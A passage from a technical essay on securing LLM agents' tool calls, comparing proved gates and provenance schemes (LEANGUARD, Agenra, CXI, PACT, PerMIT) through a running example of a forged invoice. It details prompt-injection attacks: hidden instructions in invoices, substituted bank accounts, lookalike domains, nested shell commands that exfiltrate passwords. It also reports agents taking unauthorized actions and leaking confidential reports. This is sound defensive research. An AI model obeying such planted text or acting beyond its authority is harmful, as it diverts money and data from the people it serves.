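$$t(s,u) = \begin{cases} e(s,u) & \text{if } D(s,u) = \text{allow} \\ s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The gate and the tool together satisfy C5 if $e(s,u)$ is valid whenever $s$ is valid and the gate allows the call. The certifier therefore has to establish what the gate allows and what the tool does with an allowed call.

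In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) proved a result about the gate. They wrote the gate in Lean, a programming language that lets a programmer state a claim about a program and supply a proof, which a small trusted checker accepts or rejects. When the model proposes a call, an adapter, ordinary code connected to the company's database, looks up the relevant facts, such as who owns an order. Nothing the model writes counts as evidence. The gate allows the call only if at least one "permit" rule allows it, every "requirement" rule that applies to it holds, no "forbid" rule applies to it, and no rule produces an error.

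Without the condition on errors, a rule that the vendor's account is not frozen might come out as true because the gate found no record of the account. Rules can also refer to the past, for example by requiring the agent to look up an order before changing it, or by allowing a change only once. Before an allowed call runs, the gate records a reservation. If the tool's response never arrives, the reservation stays in place, so the agent cannot repeat a one-time action when it is unclear whether the first attempt worked.

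Sankar and colleagues gave the rules a separate mathematical meaning and proved that the gate's decision agrees with it for every possible history. This proof rules out bugs in the gate's logic, but the rules themselves could still be wrong. For their customer-service experiments, a language model helped draft the 45 rules from written policies and people corrected them by hand. The proof would not detect a mistake made at that stage. The guarantee also assumes that the adapter reports the database accurately and that every call with consequences passes through the gate. The theorem does not cover the tool's own code, $e$ in the formula.

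Sankar and colleagues tested the gate with five Qwen models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for shops, airlines and phone companies. Without the gate, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the rules forbid. With it, they carried out none, and the gate stopped 1,702 calls. The design guarantees this zero, so the result mainly confirms that the researchers connected the gate correctly. A more informative test had a language model judge whether agents had broken the original written policy. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without the gate and 6.5% with a gate that also explained its refusals. An audit of the 88 conversations behind the 6.5% figure found mistakes by the judge, but also requirements that nobody had turned into rules.

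### Permissions that run out

A daily limit is a permission that the agent uses up, and it is easy to get the interactions between such permissions wrong. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for them, with a gate that also runs in Lean. For each tool, a developer declares its effects, such as sending a message to a particular address. The gate checks two lists of permissions, one for the user and one for the application, and both must allow the call. Each permission has a quota. In each list, the gate uses the first permission that matches the effect and has quota left, and it deducts from that quota before the tool runs. The deduction stands even if the tool fails.

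The proofs establish that no permission exceeds its quota, however the agent behaves. They also cover where an argument came from and single-use approvals. But the quotas limit the number of effects, not their dollar value. A company could approximate a daily spending limit by allowing two payments of at most $5,000 each, which caps the total at $10,000 but also blocks a third payment of $40. The theorem also treats each permission separately. If the company gives each of 20 vendors its own permission, the proof doesn't cap the combined payments below the sum of the 20 separate limits.

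Suppose the list contains a permission to pay vendor B once, followed by a permission to pay vendor A once. The agent can pay A and then B. Now the company widens the permission for B so that it covers either vendor. When the agent pays A, the gate uses the widened permission because it comes first. Although the company only added rights, the agent can no longer make the payment to B that the company wanted, and it can use the remaining permission to pay A a second time, which the company did not want. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues use the same example with two deletions.

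They therefore built a check that compares an old list with a new one and tries to prove that every sequence of calls that worked before will still work. On 51 changes they wrote themselves, it approved all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that did not. However, a change can pass the check and still allow harm. In one of their examples, an agent may send a report once. Raising that quota to two passes the check because everything that worked before still works, but the agent can now send the report twice.

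The proofs assume that calls run one at a time, which a lock in the software enforces. They also assume that the unproved Python code correctly passes each call to the gate and then to the tool, and that tools perform only the effects the developer declared. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues violated the last assumption by registering a batch-deletion tool that declared fewer deletions than it performs, and the gate let through an undeclared deletion.

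In trials with live models, fixed attacks caused an unguarded Qwen agent to send a confidential report without authorization in 15 of 20 attempts. Both Agenra and a guard that the researchers wrote by hand for the same task reduced this to zero, so the experiment doesn't show that a proved gate blocks more attacks than a carefully written one. The proof covers calls that nobody thought to try, and 20 attempts cannot measure that coverage.

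### Finding the missing rule

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) applied the approach to an agent that manages files. It used Hoare logic, a method from the 1960s for reasoning about programs, which describes an action by what must be true before it and what must be true after it. Before deleting a file, for instance, the gate might check that the file is inside the permitted folder, belongs to the user and is more than 30 days old. After each action, the software checks the result. A record of the session links the actions, so that each begins in the state where the previous one ended.

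Koomullil proved in Lean that every step in an accepted session satisfied its declared conditions. The proof uses no unproved assumptions, which is unusual, but he points out that this doesn't show the conditions were sensible. He then tested the gate with 18 unsafe actions. GPT-5, the model behind the agent, had almost always refused to follow planted instructions, so he inserted the actions directly into its sessions and tested only the gate.

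The gate blocked 12 of the 18, or 67%, short of the 95% target Koomullil had set in advance. A simpler filter that looked for forbidden patterns blocked 28%. The gate blocked none of the six legitimate actions that changed or removed files. These figures are rough because there were so few cases, and Koomullil's 95% interval for the gate's 67% runs from 44% to 89%.

Five of the six misses were deletions in a task whose rules allowed five deletions, and the gate blocked a sixth deletion. The remaining miss moved a recently changed file, and the rule for moving files had left out the age check. Koomullil argues, correctly, that the gate did what the rules required in all six cases. But the experiment still counted those actions as unsafe, and a user who lost five files would agree. As with the forged invoices, each step was permitted, but the specification did not express what the owner wanted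 to protect.

Developers can find such omissions more systematically by starting from the losses an agent could cause. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which engineers use to find hazards in aircraft and self-driving cars. The developer lists the people an agent affects, what each of them values and how the system could cause them to lose it. The losses that matter become requirements, and the requirements become rules about the order of tool calls and where data may go. For the invoices, the developer would start with the company losing its cash and ask how that could happen, which would give them a fair chance of thinking of many small payments.

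One example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. It moves a work meeting because the user has a medical appointment, then reveals the reason in an email to a colleague. One of the resulting rules blocks emails containing information that should be kept private from the recipient. Another requires the agent to notify every attendee after changing an event. A gate that only rejects tool calls can enforce the first rule but not the second, because it cannot make the agent send an email.

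Doshi and colleagues tested the proposal only on a model of the calendar agent. They wrote the model in Alloy, a language for describing systems, which has an analyser that searches for counterexamples up to a chosen size. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found sequences that leaked private information. With the rules, it found none, and useful sequences remained possible. They had not built the software that would intercept real tool calls, and left that and an evaluation on real tools to future work. The example shows that the rules can be consistent with each other, but not that developers who follow the method would find the hazards that matter.

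A bounded search is also weaker than induction, because a fault could need more steps than the search covers. Search time also rises quickly with the number of steps. When Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues searched the possible sequences in their report-sending example, six steps took under a second and eight took more than two and a half minutes. The payment proof covers any number of steps without a search.

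### Procedures that contain a language model

So far the model has chosen the arguments and the certified program has contained only ordinary code. A company might want a model inside the program as well. For example, a tool called `record_invoice` could take the file a vendor sent, have a model read the amount, and enter it in the ledger. If $m$ is the model and $c$ is the code around it, the procedure is

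$$t(s,u) = c(s, m(u))$$

The procedure satisfies C5 if $c(s,y)$ is valid for every valid $s$ and every output $y$ that the model could produce. The examiner again has to assume that the model could produce any text, so the condition depends only on $c$. An examiner can therefore certify the procedure if every output that the surrounding code lets through is acceptable.

Whether a tool can be certified when a model picks its arguments depends on what the specification requires. Suppose the model sorts expenses into categories and the tool's code accepts only names from the company's list of accounts. If the specification allows any category on the list, the tool can be certified, even though the model may file office chairs under travel. It can't be certified if the specification requires the right category, because the code can't check which category is right. Similarly, when the model reads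 an invoice, the code can check that the amount is a positive number, but it can't check that the invoice says $4,200 without another source, such as the purchase order. If the code rejects any amount that doesn't match the purchase order, a misreading delays the payment but doesn't corrupt the ledger.

Developers often offer a success rate instead. If a model reads 99.9% of invoices correctly, a company that processes 10,000 invoices a year should still expect about ten wrong entries. Even 3,000 tests without an error are consistent with a true error rate of about one in a thousand. These estimates apply only to invoices like those in the test. An attacker will look for an invoice that the model misreads and can send it as often as the mailbox allows. Doshi and colleagues make this argument against model-based safeguards in general, since a persistent attacker may need to succeed only once.

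Sankar and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in their experiments. Some calls required the customer's confirmation, and a language model stood in for the screen where the customer would have given it. The proof covers whether a confirmation exists and whether the agent has already used it, but not whether the customer agreed. Their audit found cases in which this model had produced incorrect confirmations, and the gate had correctly applied its rules to them.

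When a certificate depends on a model's judgement, such as whether a document supports a claim, Koomullil states that judgement as a named assumption and lists it with the proof. This is more transparent than hiding the model inside a certified program, but the reader must still decide whether to believe the assumption. For a payment, the company would still need to find out whether the model had read the amount correctly. A success rate helps the company decide whether to trust the model's reading and estimate how many invoices will need a person's attention, but it does not satisfy C5, which allows no exceptions.

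### What narrow tools cost

An examiner can certify `pay_invoice` because it does so little. It cannot issue a refund, split a bill between two departments or pay in euros, and each of those needs its own certified tool. A tool that accepts any database command could do all of them, but nobody can certify it. Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules in 583 lines to cover 43 tools, a modest amount of work for three businesses with fixed procedures. They also needed reviewed descriptions of 199 tools for a larger set of experiments on DTap, a collection of attacks and ordinary tasks for testing agents.

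In those experiments, agents could read the customer's records and public data but could not change anything. Attacks that placed malicious instructions directly in the request succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Part of that drop came from the medical tasks, where the gate refused to register patients, which blocked most of what followed. Without those tasks, success still fell from 60.2% to 24.3%. Success stayed about the same on the telecom tasks, which rarely required changes.

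The read-only setup exaggerates both the protection and the drawbacks, since a company would normally grant some permission to write. In the customer-service experiments, which are closer to normal use, agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the gate and 68.9% with it. When the gate also told the agent which rule it had broken, agents completed 70.9%, and the remaining difference from the unguarded agents could be due to chance. For the shop, completion fell from 73.9% to 66.0% even with the explanations. Some of the refusals there came from a rule that was stricter than the shop's written policy, so a more careful specification might recover part of the loss.

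Lean can sometimes find an acceptable replacement for a rejected call. In a replay of 252 refusals caused by bad arguments, the software found a replacement and proved it acceptable in 88 cases, usually by sending a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received these suggestions, so the effect of the suggestions on real tasks is unknown. For invoices, a replacement also has to make business sense. If $8,400 of a $10,000 limit has already been spent, paying $1,600 towards a $4,200 invoice would satisfy the rules, but the vendor might be unhappy with a partial payment.

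The gate also stops calls whose effects it cannot determine, and general shell commands made up almost half of these in the DTap experiments. This causes little trouble for an accounts department, which pays invoices in much the same way every week and can send the exceptions to a person. Doshi and colleagues likewise recommend agents with narrow tasks and warn that people who receive too many requests for confirmation stop reading them. But much of a software-writing agent's job is running unfamiliar commands. A developer cannot certify those commands one by one, but can confine them to a machine that holds nothing valuable.

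## Why can a certified tool still do what an attacker wants?

Suppose an attacker copies a real vendor's invoice for $4,200, replaces the bank account with their own and emails it to the company. The ledger already lists the genuine invoice as number 9304. The model takes the account from the email and requests this:

`pay_invoice(invoice_id="9304", account="5550-1893", amount=4200.00)`

The call matches the tool's schema, which specifies argument names and types, and passes every check in `pay_invoice`. The books balance afterwards, and that night the ledger agrees with the bank statement because $4,200 did leave the account. Every condition the examiner certified has held, but the attacker has the money. The company will probably find out when the vendor asks why it hasn't been paid.

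### Valid records and authorized choices

The examiner's proof contains no mistake. Let $i$ be the invoice, $k$ the bank account and $a$ the amount. The ledger has entries for the invoice and the amount but none for the destination. If $s$ is the state of the ledger, then for any two accounts $k$ and $k'$

$$t(s,(i,k,a)) = t(s,(i,k',a))$$

The ledger is identical whether a payment goes to the vendor or to a thief, so a specification that accepts it in one case must accept it in the other.

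The log does record the account, so the company could require every account in the log to match the vendor registry. It would be even simpler to remove the account argument from `pay_invoice`, so that the model supplies only the invoice and the amount and the tool looks up the account itself. Either change stops this theft, and a company with a reliable registry should make one of them before trying anything more elaborate. The attacker would then have to change the registry, so the same problem would arise with whichever tool edits it.

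Checking the records doesn't stop every attack, though. Suppose half of the vendor's goods arrived broken, and the clerk is withholding payment until replacements come. The vendor emails another copy of the invoice with a hidden sentence telling the agent to pay at once. The model calls `pay_invoice` with the right invoice, the registered account and the right amount. The ledger, the registry and the log now look the same as if the clerk had asked for the payment. The company could keep a list of disputed invoices and have the tool check it, but that helps only if somebody has entered the dispute.

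Validity is a property of the records after a call. Authority concerns who may determine each part of the call, and whether someone entitled to request the call did so. **Argument authority** is the right of a source, such as the user or the vendor registry, to determine the value of a given argument. The vendor's email may reasonably determine which invoice number the agent looks up, but not where the money goes or when. Two identical calls can differ in authority because different sources led to them, so a gate that checks only the call cannot distinguish them.

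### Permission for the fields, the effect and the call

In Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI), Santos-Grueiro calls this failure authority laundering. A value that should serve only as evidence gains the power to select or trigger an action. CXI therefore sorts information by what it may influence. Trusted state includes the user's request, the company's policy and its registries. Writable context is anything an attacker could have written or influenced, such as an email or a summary of one. A protected field is any part of a call that selects, authorizes or changes an outside effect, such as the tool's name or a recipient. If $W$ is writable context, $X$ a protected field and $D$ a typed release, the central rule is

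$$W \not\to X \quad \text{unless} \quad W \to D \to X$$

A typed release is a narrow value that trusted code has checked and approved for one field. Suppose the model reads the number 9304 in the email. Code standardizes the number and looks for it among the unpaid invoices. If it finds a match, it issues a release that names `invoice_id` as the only destination, so the same digits cannot fill `amount`. Clark and Wilson's upgrade from UDI to CDI is broader, because once a TP has turned an emailed figure into a ledger entry, every program certified to use the ledger may rely on that figure for any purpose.

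Opaque data is untrusted text that the gate lets through unchanged but that carries no authority. For example, the agent might copy the invoice's wording into a note on the payment record. If another agent later reads the note, the text counts as writable context again.

Applied to the invoice system, the scheme might divide authority like this:

| Part of the call | Who or what may determine it | What the email may contribute |
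|---|---|---|
| The choice of `pay_invoice` | The clerk's request and the company's policy | Nothing |
| `invoice_id` | The list of unpaid invoices | A number, once code has found it on the list |
| `account` | The vendor registry | Nothing |
| `amount` | The unpaid balance in the ledger | Nothing |
| A note for the company's files | Any source | Any text, as long as no program acts on it |
| Making the payment now | The clerk's request | Nothing |

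The rule covers influence as well as copying. If an email leads the model to pay vendor B instead of vendor A, the model may still copy B's account number exactly from the registry. The number then comes from a trusted source, but the email determined which vendor's number was used. CXI therefore treats the number as derived from the email and rejects it. For each protected field, the gate requires that every source that influenced the value was permitted to do so, and that at least one source authorizes the value itself.

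To apply this test, the gate needs information about what influenced the model, which Clark and Wilson's triples do not record. CXI gets this information by controlling the model's input while it writes. In the strictest version, the software builds a fresh prompt for each protected field, containing only trusted information and releases valid for that field. To fill in `account`, the model would receive the clerk's request and the registry but not the email. Ordinary code then assembles the fields into a call. A company that rents a model from a provider can control the prompts in the same way, but it cannot inspect what happens inside the provider's system.

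Correct fields are not enough for the gate to run a call. Some arguments are instructions to another program, such as a database command, and these need permission for their exact effect. The call itself also needs permission, which covers repeats, retries and the order of calls. This last requirement protects the clerk who is withholding payment, because the vendor's email has no authority to start a payment even if its details are correct. All the permissions must refer to the same manifest, a record of the exact action, so the agent cannot use a permission for one payment to make another.

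### What the tests of CXI measured

Santos-Grueiro first compared CXI with a plain schema on 192 constructed cases. With only the schema, untrusted text filled protected fields and unauthorized actions ran in every case. With CXI, no unauthorized action ran, and the gate still admitted the legitimate actions. The comparison confirms that checking whether a call is well formed does not show who chose its values.

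A larger test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated office, banking and travel tasks while exposed to text planted to divert them. Over 720 episodes and 1,739 model calls, Santos-Grueiro observed no escapes, meaning no unauthorized field, effect or call that ran. Only 204 actions received permission to run under the full check of exact effects, so the evidence about escapes comes from those actions rather than all 1,739 calls. The agents completed 199 tasks safely, but that total combines six experimental conditions with different defenses, so dividing it by 720 does not give CXI's completion rate.

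In another 400 episodes, agents changed code in software repositories. They completed 231 tasks safely, again with no observed escapes. In 73 episodes the software could not interpret the model's output, and in 61 more the proposed change was not authorized. Those 134 episodes ended before anything ran, so they could not have produced an escape. In the remaining 35, an authorized change ran but did not complete the task, which shows that authorizing a change is no evidence that the change is good.

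The zeros are meaningful because the models did select and write unauthorized actions. In one adversarial test, models that could choose between an authorized and an unauthorized action chose the unauthorized one 196 times out of 300. Stating the policy in the prompt reduced this to 67. In a separate test, models wrote 240 complete actions themselves, and 45 of these had unauthorized fields, none of which reached execution.

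However, an escape is defined relative to the policy, so the count misses any field that the policy's author forgot to protect. Such omissions are easy to make. Santos-Grueiro audited his own policies for 149 fields across 24 kinds of action and found 18 problems, nine of which he rated as severe. Some fields accepted untrusted text too freely, and others contained executable instructions that the policy treated as plain data. He reports that no blocking problems remained afterwards, but other companies would still make mistakes in the policies they write.

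### Other ways to decide where a value may come from

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page has to determine the body of the email but must not determine the recipient. A gate that checks only whether untrusted text influenced the call can't distinguish the honest summary from an email that the page has redirected to an attacker, because untrusted text influenced both. It must therefore block both emails or allow both. The paper proves that no gate that gives each tool a single trust rule can separate the two cases.

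The PACT system gives each argument of a tool call a role, and each role a minimum level of trust. Untrusted text may supply "content", such as the body of an email, but may not set a "target", such as a recipient or a bank account. PACT also tracks provenance, the record of where a value came from. When the agent combines values, the result keeps all their sources and the lowest of their trust levels. An attacker therefore cannot make an account number trusted by getting the agent to save it in a file and read it back later. In a controlled test, removing this tracking between steps reduced the share of attacks blocked from 100% to 80%.

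*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) relies on the user instead. It is designed for agents that keep information between sessions. The main model cannot read text from tools until somebody accepts it, and works with reference numbers until then. When the agent calls a sensitive tool, each argument must match, character for character, something the user typed or accepted for that tool. For the forged invoice, the clerk would see account 5550-1893 and its source, and would have to accept the account before the payment could run.

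Jiang and colleagues proved this property in Lean for any attack and any behaviour by the model. The proof assumes that users intend every value they accept. But a clerk may well accept an unfamiliar account on a convincing invoice, and the thief is then paid even though the theorem holds. A language model can decide in the clerk's place, but the proof does not cover the model's accuracy.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes a system that avoids asking the user about each value. It is built for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, where trusted menus and a stranger's text appear side by side. Before a value from an untrusted part of the screen can affect an important action, it must pass a check called robust endorsement. A component that has never seen the value uses trusted sources to work out what to expect,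 and ordinary code then compares the value with that expectation. For the forged invoice, the vendor registry would supply 7720-4416, the email would supply 5550-1893, and the comparison would fail.

An attacker can therefore cause a refusal but cannot pass a value of their choice. The component must not see the value first, because the value could contain text that influences the component's decision. If the agent asked a second model whether a software package was the right one, an attacker could name the package "this-is-the-right-package". Checking the value's type does not help either, because a thief's account number has the same format as a vendor's. Refusals can still cause harm, since an attacker who floods the company with altered invoices could delay payments to real vendors.

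### Correct values in the wrong combination

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge a limit of PerMIT: "The policy authorizes exact values for tools, not complete transactions." An acceptance does not record which argument the value was for, which task it belonged to or which other values it went with. Suppose the clerk has paid 20 vendors and accepted each one's invoice number and account. The agent may now pair any of the 20 invoices with any of the 20 accounts, and only 20 of those 400 combinations are correct. A dishonest vendor whose account the clerk accepted last month could receive a payment meant for someone else, and the clerk would see no new request.

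The agent can also use an accepted value in the wrong argument. If the clerk accepted 8817 as an invoice number, the agent could submit it as an amount of $8,817. The certified tool, `pay_invoice`, would reject that amount if it exceeded the unpaid balance. It would not catch the swapped accounts, because the ledger has no condition on the destination. Approving the whole payment instead of its parts would prevent both errors, but the clerk would have to approve every payment.

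PACT checks each argument against its source, but not whether the call should happen. Fan and colleagues exclude attacks in which the model calls a dangerous tool with trusted values. If the vendor's hidden sentence leads the model to pay a disputed invoice using only details from the company's own records, PACT has no basis for blocking the payment. Santos-Grueiro tested a simplified imitation of this kind of check on 20 constructed attacks. It stopped 12, while CXI stopped all 20. These results do not measure PACT itself, and the attacks were designed to exercise CXI's separate checks.

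Endorsement is only as strict as the expectation, which Seip and colleagues allow to be one value, a short list or a pattern. If the clerk asks the agent to pay vendor V-2041, the expectation is that vendor's account. If the expectation were only "an account in the registry", an attacker who is also a vendor could substitute their own account. Endorsement also depends on where the expectation comes from. In their experiments, Seip and colleagues treated GitHub, where anyone can publish software, as trusted for some tasks. They conceded that attackers could in principle manipulate it, but without it the agent could not have checked which repository it needed.

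### What the checks cost in completed tasks

Fan and colleagues also used AgentDojo, with 97 ordinary tasks and 27 attacks. On three of the five models they tested, PACT stopped every attack, and agents completed 38.1% to 46.4% of the ordinary tasks. CaMeL, an earlier system, plans from the user's request and keeps untrusted text away from the planning model. It also stopped every attack on those models, but agents completed only 28.9% to 30.9% of the ordinary tasks. Without a defense, agents completed 46.4% to 59.8%.

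The improvement over CaMeL is substantial. The security gain over no defense is small in absolute terms because the unprotected agents already resisted 24 or 26 of the 27 attacks. For the other two models, the paper's text reports 96.3% security, but its results table reports 100%.

PACT's main weakness is that it relies on role and source labels that can be wrong. Ordinary code compares the labels, but PACT assigns roles automatically and uses a language model to trace some of the values. On 20 real tools, it gave arguments the correct role 87.1% of the time and identified the correct source 77.4% of the time. When the source is unclear, PACT assumes the less trusted one, so many errors block legitimate calls. If it instead labels an untrusted source as trusted, an attacker's account number could pass as the clerk's.

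Seip and colleagues wrote 78 tasks in which the attacker replaces a value the agent needs. In one of the invoice tasks, the agent must collect invoices from named vendors and forward them to accounts. The real vendor uses acme-supplies.com, but the inbox also contains a fake invoice from acme-suppliers.com. Across all the tasks, unprotected agents adopted the attacker's value 43.6% of the time with one model and 38.5% with another. Agents with endorsement never did, and their failures caused no harm. They completed about as many tasks as the unprotected agents, 50.9% against 53.4% with the first model and 69.2% against 60.3% with the second.

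The loss in performance was larger on ordinary tasks. On 99 tasks at simulated websites, completion fell from over 90% to about 50%, partly because many tasks required the agent to act on information that no trusted source could confirm. An accounts department can check most values against the company's purchase orders and registry, so the loss there might be smaller, but nobody has measured it.

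### When the text is itself the action

A software patch, which is a set of changes to a program's code, cannot be checked against a registry the way an account number can. An agent that repairs bugs usually writes a patch after reading a report from a stranger, and it cannot fix the bug unless the report influences the patch. A rule that forbade untrusted influence would therefore block all the useful work. A computer will also run the patch, which makes it dangerous in a way that a note in the company's files is not.

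CXI allows the influence but checks what the patch would do. An adapter, code written for one kind of action, works out the exact change, including the starting version, the affected files and their old and new contents. It rejects a patch that touches forbidden files, disables the automatic tests or adds a script that runs at installation. If it accepts the patch, the permission covers only that change to that version of the code, so an attacker cannot get a harmless patch approved and then alter it or apply it to a different repository.

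A certified tool can enforce restrictions on paths and scripts without judging whether a change is wise. Suppose a company's payment program has a line that rejects amounts above the unpaid balance. An attacker could report the line as a bug and say that the fix is to remove it. If the agent may edit that file, the patch could satisfy every restriction. Only a check that accounts for what the line does, or a person who reads the patch, would catch the problem.

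Seip and colleagues first check the structure of a shell command, because a list of allowed characters can't separate safe commands from harmful ones. No such list can permit `sudo apt-get install -y htop`, which installs a program that displays system activity, and block `rm -f ~/BankStatement.pdf`, which deletes a bank statement. Their parser splits a command into the program, its options and the values it acts on. The program must fit what the agent said it wanted to do, and each value needs its own endorsement. The parser refuses loops, unknown programs and commands nested inside other commands. One of their attacks puts a nested command in an address for downloading software. The nested command collects the computer's settings, including any passwords among them, and sends them to the attacker as part of the address.

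This works because commands have a grammar. The system does not endorse free text at all, because it has no comparable structure. PACT accepts untrusted text in the body of an email, but Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover harmful content in a permitted field. For example, the accounts department's reply to a vendor could contain the sentence "We accept your revised price of $6,000." The company could be bound by that sentence even if the recipient is correct and no program interprets the text. A developer can avoid this by having trusted code write routine replies and letting the model supply only checked values, such as the invoice number. Somebody has to read any reply that is less routine.

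### When the user delegates the choice

Sometimes the user tells the agent to do whatever an untrusted document says, as in Seip and colleagues' example, "follow the instructions on screen". Because the user has not said what they want done, the agent cannot check the document's instructions against it. The agent then has no reason to give a genuine instruction more authority than an injected one.

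The researchers therefore check the request before the agent starts. A language model decides whether the request describes the necessary values well enough for something trusted to confirm them, and sends vague requests back to the user. The user doesn't have to give the exact value. For example, "Install the package that prints colored output to the terminal" is specific enough because the planning model can identify the package without reading the untrusted page. In the experiments, they automatically replaced rejected requests with more specific versions, so the results do not show how well real users would rewrite them.

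A user who names a source does not give it authority over everything either. In one task, the user tells the agent to ask a colleague, Mike Chen, how to make a particular text editor the default, and then to make the change. An attacker uses Chen's replies to demand that the agent first take another, harmful action. The user wanted Chen's advice only about that setting and did not authorize him to direct other actions on the computer.

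A clerk who writes "pay the new vendor as their invoice says" creates the same difficulty. The vendor has no entry in the registry, so the software has nothing to check the invoice's account number against. The clerk may choose to accept that number, as people often do when they pay a new business. But the software should ask the clerk to approve that specific account rather than infer approval from a general instruction to deal with the invoice. A cautious company would first call the vendor on a phone number it found elsewhere.

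Some tasks have no trusted source of information, even in principle. If a user asks an agent to buy a used laptop in good condition, the seller may be the only one who knows its condition. Seip and colleagues accept that their system cannot complete such a purchase while keeping its guarantee. The user can take the risk, but checking where the information came from will not remove it.

### Confidential files and valid records

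So far the attacker has wanted the agent to do something. An attacker may also want to know something, and Clark and Wilson's rules do not address that. To see why, let a tool produce both a new state $s'$ and an output $o$, which might be an email or a message to a bank:

$$(s', o) = t(s,u)$$

C2 and C5 restrict $s'$ but place no condition on $o$. An email tool that sends the whole vendor registry to a competitor leaves the registry unchanged. The log gains an accurate entry, the books balance, and an IVP detects no error. Clark and Wilson wrote their rules for integrity, but the omission is more serious for an agent because the same program reads both the ledger and email from strangers.

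Seip and colleagues ran ten difficult attacks against Claude models through Anthropic's computer-use interface, with its safeguards on. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten, but Claude Sonnet 5 failed twice, both times by emailing a confidential sales report to someone whose address resembled a colleague's. Ten attacks are too few to estimate a failure rate. Neither email would have broken Clark and Wilson's rules, because no protected record changed.

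Argument authority would have stopped both emails, because the recipient is a protected field and an impostor's message is not allowed to determine it, but it does not stop every leak. Suppose `pay_invoice` had a reference field, the short text that appears on the vendor's bank statement. A real vendor could hide a sentence in its invoice asking the agent to put a competitor's prices in that field. The clerk has asked for the payment, and the account and amount are correct. If the policy classes the reference as content, any source may fill it, and the vendor can read the competitor's prices on its next statement.

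Integrity labels do little to prevent leaks of private data, because they record whether a source is reliable. The ledger and the registry are the company's most reliable sources, so a gate that checks only integrity will let their contents into almost any field, even though they are also among the things the company most wants to keep private. Seip and colleagues state that their system protects integrity but not confidentiality, and that the agent could still reveal private information in a public post.

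PerMIT gives partial protection. Before text that the user has never accepted can leave through a web address or a search query, the user gets a request that shows the text. But once the user has accepted a value for one purpose, the basic design lets the agent include it in later calls to any tool that the developer has not classed as sensitive. Jiang and colleagues describe a stricter option in which the user must accept the value again for each tool.

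Protecting the competitor's prices requires a second label that records who may receive each piece of information. CaMeL tracks such labels alongside integrity. Before a payment runs, the gate would check the label on the reference text and refuse the payment if the text contains anything the vendor may not see. The label must stay attached when the model summarizes or rewrites the text, so the gate again depends on an accurate record of what the model read.

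## What can validators verify, and when?

Developers use "validation" for checks that examine different things at different times. An input check examines the arguments of a call before the tool runs, as rule C5 requires. An approval check determines whether a proposed action may run, which usually requires facts that the arguments don't contain, such as who asked for a payment. A state check, such as an IVP, tests whether the records themselves meet the specification.

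The table shows how common validators would treat the call from the forged invoice, which sends $4,200 to account 5550-1893.

| Validator | What it inspects | When it runs | Result for the forged invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema check | The arguments | Before the call | Passes, because the account number has the right format |
| Policy rule in the gate | The proposed action | Before the call | Fails if a rule compares the account with the vendor registry, and otherwise passes |
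| Database constraint | The resulting state | Before a change becomes final | Passes, because the ledger has no entry for the destination |
| Test suite | The resulting state of a program's code | After someone changes the code | Does not run, because nobody changed the code |
| Nightly IVP | The resulting state | After the payment | Passes, because the books balance and agree with the bank |
| Model judge | Whatever the developer gives it | Before or after the call | Depends on what it reads |

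A database constraint is a condition that the database tests before it makes a change final, such as a rule that a balance may not fall below zero. It can therefore prevent an invalid state, whereas a nightly IVP can only find one. The invariants in Sterling's design work the same way as database constraints.

A test suite checks a program roughly as an IVP checks a ledger. If the false bug report leads an agent to delete the line that rejects payments above the unpaid balance, a test that tries to pay $42,000 on a $4,200 invoice will fail, provided the agent cannot edit the tests.

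### Comparing the ledger with the vendor's statement

Suppose the agent pays the forged invoice on March 3. The IVP passes that night and on each of the next 27 nights, because the books balance and the ledger and the bank both show $45,800 in cash.

The vendor's monthly statement arrives on March 31 and lists invoice 9304 as unpaid, while the ledger lists it as paid. The clerk asks the bank where the $4,200 went, but the thief emptied the receiving account weeks ago.

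The vendor's statement exposes the theft because the vendor knows whether the money arrived, which the ledger cannot establish. An IVP can verify external consistency only if it has a source of facts independent of the records and of anyone who might have corrupted them. The company could find the theft sooner by comparing the destination accounts on the bank statement with the vendor registry each morning. That would fail if the attacker had already changed the registry, because both would then contain the attacker's account.

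A source can also look independent when it isn't. If the vendor's statement arrives in the same inbox as the forged invoice, the attacker could also forge a statement listing the invoice as paid. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in which an agent and a judge agree because both rely on the same outdated source. It recommends giving the judge evidence that the agent did not use.

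It also warns that benchmarks often check results with access that a real company may lack. A simulated shop can inspect every account in the simulation, including the customer's, whereas a real company cannot see its vendor's bank account and has to telephone or wait for the statement.

### Can a language model serve as an IVP?

For rule C1, an ordinary program can add up debits and credits, and it always gets the same answer from the same ledger. A company has no reason to use a language model for this sum.

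A model is more useful for conditions that nobody can write as code. For example, an invoice might bill for "consulting, phase two", and the company would need to check whether the report it received is the work it ordered. Code can also reject good results. In one case from *Agent World Model* (2026), an agent had to create a routine, and a code-only check would have reported failure because the database was the same before and after. A model that also read the record of the agent's calls accepted the run because they showed that the task had succeeded and required no change.

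When code can express the condition, it tends to be more accurate than a model judge. In *OpenComputer* (2026), people judged 120 completed computer tasks. Code that read the application's data matched their judgments on 113, and a model judge that used the record of actions and screenshots matched them on 95.

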